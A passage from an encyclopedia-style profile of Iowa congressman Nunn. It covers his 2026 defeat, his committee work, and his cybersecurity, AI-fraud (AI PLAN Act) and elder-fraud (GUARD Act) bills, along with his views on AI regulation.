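Nunn received about 7,400 more votes than when he won the 3rd district seat in 2022, but Trone Garriott, the Democrat, received about 35,300 more than Axne had. River Cities' Reader's *Iowa State Board of Canvassers Certifies 2026 Midterm Election Results* (2026) puts statewide turnout at 62% of registered voters, the highest for a midterm in three decades. Turnout normally falls after a presidential election, but Nunn's vote fell by almost a quarter from 2024, while Trone Garriott's was only 4% below Baccam's that year. Some of his earlier supporters must have stayed at home and others probably switched, but the totals don't show how many did each.

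Much of the explanation lies outside the district. Democrats won three of Iowa's four House seats, all four of which Republicans had held (NewsRadio 600 WMT, *Democrats flip three U.S. House seats in Iowa, Republicans retain fourth district*, 2026), as well as a US Senate seat and the governorship. The state's congressional delegation went from six Republicans to four Democrats and two Republicans (Belin, *First take on Iowa’s 2026 election results*, 2026). Rob Sand, the Democratic candidate for governor, won by about 150,000 votes even though registered Republicans outnumbered Democrats by around 165,000. Unofficial results gave him 67% in Polk County, which contains Des Moines, and 59% in suburban Dallas County, the two counties where most 3rd district voters live.

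CBS News' *Democrat Christina Bohannan unseats Iowa GOP Rep. Mariannette Miller-Meeks in third matchup* (2026) connects the Republican losses to Trump's tariffs and the Iran war, both of which hurt Iowans. Nunn caused neither, though he had supported the war for most of the year. His margin moved about 11 points towards the Democrats from 2024, compared with about 14 across Iowa's House races. He held up a little better than his party, but in such a closely divided district he needed to do much better.

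Voters in the 3rd district have removed an incumbent from the president's party in three straight midterms: David Young, a Republican, in 2018, Axne in 2022 and Nunn in 2026. A comeback by Nunn under a Democratic president would fit that pattern, but it isn't clear whether he wants one.

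## Committee work in Congress: finance, cybersecurity and AI

Nunn joined the House Financial Services and Agriculture committees when he entered Congress in 2023, and he kept both seats after his re-election. In 2025 he also joined the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He did not sit on the Homeland Security or Armed Services committees, which do much of the House's work on cybersecurity. He therefore mostly had to pursue his speciality through banking, farming and competition with China, which helps to explain the bills he wrote.

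### What the seats let him do

The House Financial Services Committee handles banking, securities, insurance, housing and financial crime. In his first term Nunn sat on its national security subcommittee, which covers areas such as money laundering and sanctions, and The Record noted that he raised cyber issues at the committee's hearings. Most House bills never get out of committee, so a seat is especially valuable when a member's own bill goes there. Nunn could question witnesses about the problem the bill addressed, negotiate its wording and vote on it. The two bills discussed below, the AI PLAN Act and the GUARD Act, both went through the committee.

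Nunn's office lists him on two House Agriculture subcommittees in his second term. One covers general farm commodities, risk management and credit, including crop insurance and farm loans. The other covers commodity markets, digital assets and rural development, which gave him a say over futures trading, parts of cryptocurrency policy and federal aid to small towns, including for their water systems.

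The China committee can investigate, hold hearings and recommend new laws, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. It mainly gave Nunn a platform to discuss a subject he had followed since his time on the NSC staff.

### Four cyber bills in the first term

The Record estimated that by the spring of 2024 Nunn had proposed perhaps more bills to protect critical sectors from cyberattack than any other first-term member.

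Nunn introduced the first bill in April 2023, after a cyberattack shut down the Des Moines public schools that January. It would have given schools more help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that advises organisations on defending their networks, and collected information about threats to schools in one place. He said the breach would affect hundreds of students for the rest of their lives.

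In June 2023 Nunn and Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed that the Department of Agriculture's local support teams offer cybersecurity help to rural water systems. The United States has more than 150,000 public water systems, and many are too small to employ a security specialist. Using teams that already work with rural communities is a cheap way to reach these systems, though a visiting adviser can't monitor a network every day.

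Shortly afterwards Nunn introduced a bill to create Regional Agriculture Cybersecurity Centers at universities. The centres would have done research, monitored threats and designed technology to protect farms and food plants from hackers trying to taint food or steal trade secrets. He wanted universities to advise their local communities on security, and his model was a programme at Iowa State University that the Department of Agriculture funds. Iowa State would have been an obvious candidate for one of the centres.

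The fourth bill, also from 2023, would have barred the government from using Chinese-owned infrastructure for blockchain, the shared record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, in which many computers keep matching copies of the same record. Nunn wrote the bill with Abigail Spanberger, a Virginia Democrat and former CIA officer. He told The Record that China's dominance of blockchain was "a thousand times worse" than anything it was doing with TikTok. That is hard to believe, since TikTok had well over 100 million American users at the time. The bill was more modest than his rhetoric and covered only the government's own systems.

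None of the four bills appears to have become law before that Congress ended in January 2025, when all unpassed bills lapsed. This is usual for a new member's bills. His first-term cyber record therefore consists of proposals, and The Record's count measures how much he proposed.

### Mike Gallagher's successor?

Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, left the House in April 2024. He had chaired both the China committee and the Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, and co-led the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose work produced dozens of reforms. Nunn said the departure left "a real void" on cyber policy. The Record called Nunn a leading contender to fill it and said he had probably entered Congress with more cyber experience than any previous new member.

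Gallagher's chairmanships went to different members. John Moolenaar of Michigan took over the China committee, and Don Bacon of Nebraska later chaired the Armed Services subcommittee. Nunn joined the China committee in 2025 but did not gain a chairmanship that would have let him set the House's cyber agenda. Gallagher's influence had come largely from his chairmanships, and expertise alone was probably not enough to replace them. Nunn became one of several Republicans active on cyber, and his defeat in 2026 means he cannot take on a larger role unless he returns to the House.

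### What the AI PLAN Act would require

Nunn introduced the AI PLAN (Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities) Act with Spanberger on 21 March 2024. His announcement, *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Against Artificial Intelligence Misinformation* (2024), cited criminals who cloned children's voices to demand ransoms from their parents. It also cited a fake image of a Pentagon explosion that had disturbed the stock market. It discussed state-backed hackers at length but offered no evidence that a foreign state had made the image.

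The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Spanberger had since left the House, so Nunn reintroduced it on 14 March 2025 with Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee.

The text that Nunn's office published, U.S. Congress' *AI PLAN Act* (2025), gives the work to the Secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, they would have to send Congress a joint report containing:

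- a description of the policies and procedures that agencies use together to defend markets, businesses, supply chains and individuals against financial crime committed with AI;
- a list of technology and other resources that the government could use against it immediately;
- a list of the further technology, staff and money that federal agencies need.

The report would have to consider deepfakes, voice cloning, synthetic identities (invented people, whom criminals often assemble from real and false personal details), foreign election interference, false signals that disrupt markets, and digital fraud in general. Within 90 days of each report, the three departments would have to recommend new laws to Congress and set out best practices for businesses and government bodies. If the president signed the bill in mid-December 2026, the first report would be due around mid-June 2027 and the first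 recommendations by about September.

The secretaries would have to consult six other officials, including the Attorney General, the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the director of NIST, the standards agency. Like Obama's 2013 order, the bill relies on coordination between departments and voluntary advice to companies.

Nunn made few changes between the two versions. The 2024 text, recorded as *AI PLAN Act* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, did not require the list of tools ready for immediate use and left out the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its official title referred to "a report", while the 2025 title refers to "a strategy", but the 2025 bill still requires a report. It does not require the departments to adopt a strategy or carry one out, so an administration could comply by describing what it already does and listing what it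 lacks.

### What it leaves out

The bill creates no new crimes or penalties, puts no duties on AI developers, banks or social media companies, and gives no agency new investigative powers. It calls for the departments to estimate the budget they need but provides no money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) found no mandates on businesses or on state and local governments in the version that left committee. It estimated the cost at under $500,000 a year and about $1 million in total up to 2031, mostly for staff time in the three departments.

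His office's summaries go beyond the text of the bill. *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Combat Artificial Intelligence Misinformation* (2025) lists "Implement new, cross-jurisdictional techniques" and the promotion of American innovation as parts of the plan, but neither is in the bill. His office also warns that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, collects Americans' data, but the bill deals with financial crime, and gathering data through an app would rarely count as that. Election interference is an awkward fit for the same reason. Nunn probably had a wider bill on AI misuse in mind and framed it around financial crime, which had the advantage of sending it to a committee he sat on.

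A report could still be useful. Responsibility for fighting fraud is scattered across many agencies, and an itemised list of needs would give Congress something to fund. But an annual report is slow for a technology that changes within months, and three departments would share the job with nobody clearly in charge. *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* (Schoeff, 2026) describes a stronger design from Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, whose bill would set up a permanent White House office to coordinate federal, state and private efforts against scams.

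### From committee to the House calendar

By December 2025, the AI PLAN Act had seven co-sponsors, five of them Democrats (GovInfo, 2025). The Democrats included Eugene Vindman, who won Spanberger's old seat in Virginia.

Congress Docket, a site that tracks committee business, lists the bill for a subcommittee hearing on AI in September 2025. The staff memo for the House Financial Services Committee's *From Principles to Policy* (2025) also lists it on the agenda for a full committee hearing on 10 December. Witnesses at the December hearing came from Google Cloud, Nasdaq, the property site Zillow, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the consumer group Public Citizen.

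On 13 May 2026 the committee approved Nunn's bill by 52 votes to 0. At the same meeting, a bill from the chairman, French Hill, to let financial firms test AI products under lighter regulation passed by only 33 to 19, according to America's Credit Unions' *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* (2026). Hill's bill was more contentious because it would change how regulators treat companies. Nunn's asked the government for a plan against fraud, which few politicians oppose.

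The committee sent an amended version of the bill to the full House on 24 June, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act* (2026). CBO's summary suggests that the main provisions stayed the same. It also mentions costs at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which was not among the six bodies named in Nunn's text, so the amendment probably added at least one banking regulator to the consultations.

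The bill then went onto the Union Calendar, the list of bills with budgetary effects that are ready for a House vote. Modern Action's *AI PLAN Act*, a page for people who want to write to Congress about the bill, lists this as the latest action. A place on the calendar doesn't guarantee a vote, because the majority's leaders choose what reaches the floor. In 2026, the committee's Republicans urged passage in a report on fraud, according to PYMNTS's *House Republicans Urge Expanded Use of AI to Combat Financial Fraud*. They apparently wrote the report without the Democrats, even though most of the bill's co-sponsors were Democrats.

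Other AI bills also stalled, and none of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then left Washington until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). By early December, there was still no sign of a vote on the AI PLAN Act. Unless both chambers pass it first, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, the day Nunn leaves office, and another member would have to reintroduce it.

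### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act (*Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception Act*) has gone further. Nunn introduced it in April 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025) and worked on it with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican. One of its targets is "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends months building a relationship with a victim before taking as much money as possible.

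Such cases are often too small for federal investigators and too technical for local police. Reddick (2026), in *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools*, explains that the bill would let police forces spend money from five existing Justice Department grant programmes on fraud investigations. They could hire analysts, buy software and train officers to trace stolen cryptocurrency. Federal agencies could also help with the tracing. Since the bill adds no money, a force that uses a grant for this will have less for other work.

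Nunn has argued for the bill using figures of varying quality. In *Nunn Bills to Protect Retirees from Fraud, Combat AI Threats* (2026), he cited FBI data showing that Iowans lost $96 million to fraud in 2025, over $44 million more than the year before. *fighting for our seniors* (2025) put the "true cost" to older Iowans at nearly $750 million, though they had reported losses of $42.6 million in 2023. The real total is surely higher than that because many victims never report a scam. But the $750 million figure is almost 18 times the reported losses, based on a federal estimate, and is best treated as a rough guess.

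The GUARD Act also cleared committee 52 to 0 on 13 May 2026. The House passed it on 15 September, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bill to Give Local Police More Tools* (2026), shortly before members went home. A Senate version from Britt and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, has been ready for a vote since February. U.S. Congress' *Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception Act* (2026) lists Chuck Grassley, Nunn's former employer, among the Senate bill's co-sponsors. In mid-November, Schoeff reported, it was unclear whether the Senate would act before the end of the year. The same January deadline applies, but an aide to Britt said the work would remain a priority in the next Congress, so this bill has a better chance of outlasting Nunn's time in the House.

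### His views on AI and regulation

Nunn's main concern about AI is misuse. In 2024 he told The Record that hoaxes such as fake kidnapping calls had "a low barrier to entry, but a highly effective capability". In statements on the AI PLAN Act, he named China, North Korea, Russia and Iran as likely to use AI for fraud and misinformation.

He was much less worried about the companies that build AI. President Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report the results of their safety tests. Nunn objected that the law was meant for wartime and that the country was not "in an artificial intelligence war frame right now". He accused officials of writing rules before they knew how AI would develop, and wanted "a long runway for the tech innovators" because America's adversaries had no guardrails.

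Parts of this argument are weak. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act well outside wartime, including Trump for ventilators in 2020, so Nunn's objection is stronger as a claim about good policy than about the law's purpose. China also had some guardrails. It has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, though such rules would hardly restrain its state hackers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which settled the dispute over it in Nunn's favour.

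Nunn was more willing to regulate infrastructure. He complained that a home loan comes with many requirements while food distribution and water supply have no comparable rules on cybersecurity. This fits with his position on AI, because he wants the government to punish attackers and protect their targets, and to leave the makers of new technology mostly alone. Water plants are also familiar to regulators, and the harm from their failure is easy to foresee, so one could reasonably favour rules for them and still think it too early to write rules for AI.

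Criminals can use the same AI models as everyone else. To judge what a fraudster could do next year, the Treasury would want to know what the newest models can do, and developers' test results are some of the best evidence. Nunn opposed the requirement that gave the government those results. He could have objected to Biden's use of an emergency law and still proposed an ordinary reporting rule, but his AI PLAN Act doesn't include one.

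His later statements kept the same balance, with slightly more emphasis on innovation. In 2024 he wanted a plan to "strengthen our defenses and thwart their attacks". By March 2025 he wanted one that "supports innovation while protecting American businesses, markets, and families". In May 2026 he said that China and other adversaries were "weaponizing artificial intelligence" to manipulate markets and defraud consumers, though he gave no example of a market they had manipulated. He still wanted the United States to stay "at the forefront of AI innovation" and still proposed no new duties for the companies developing AI.
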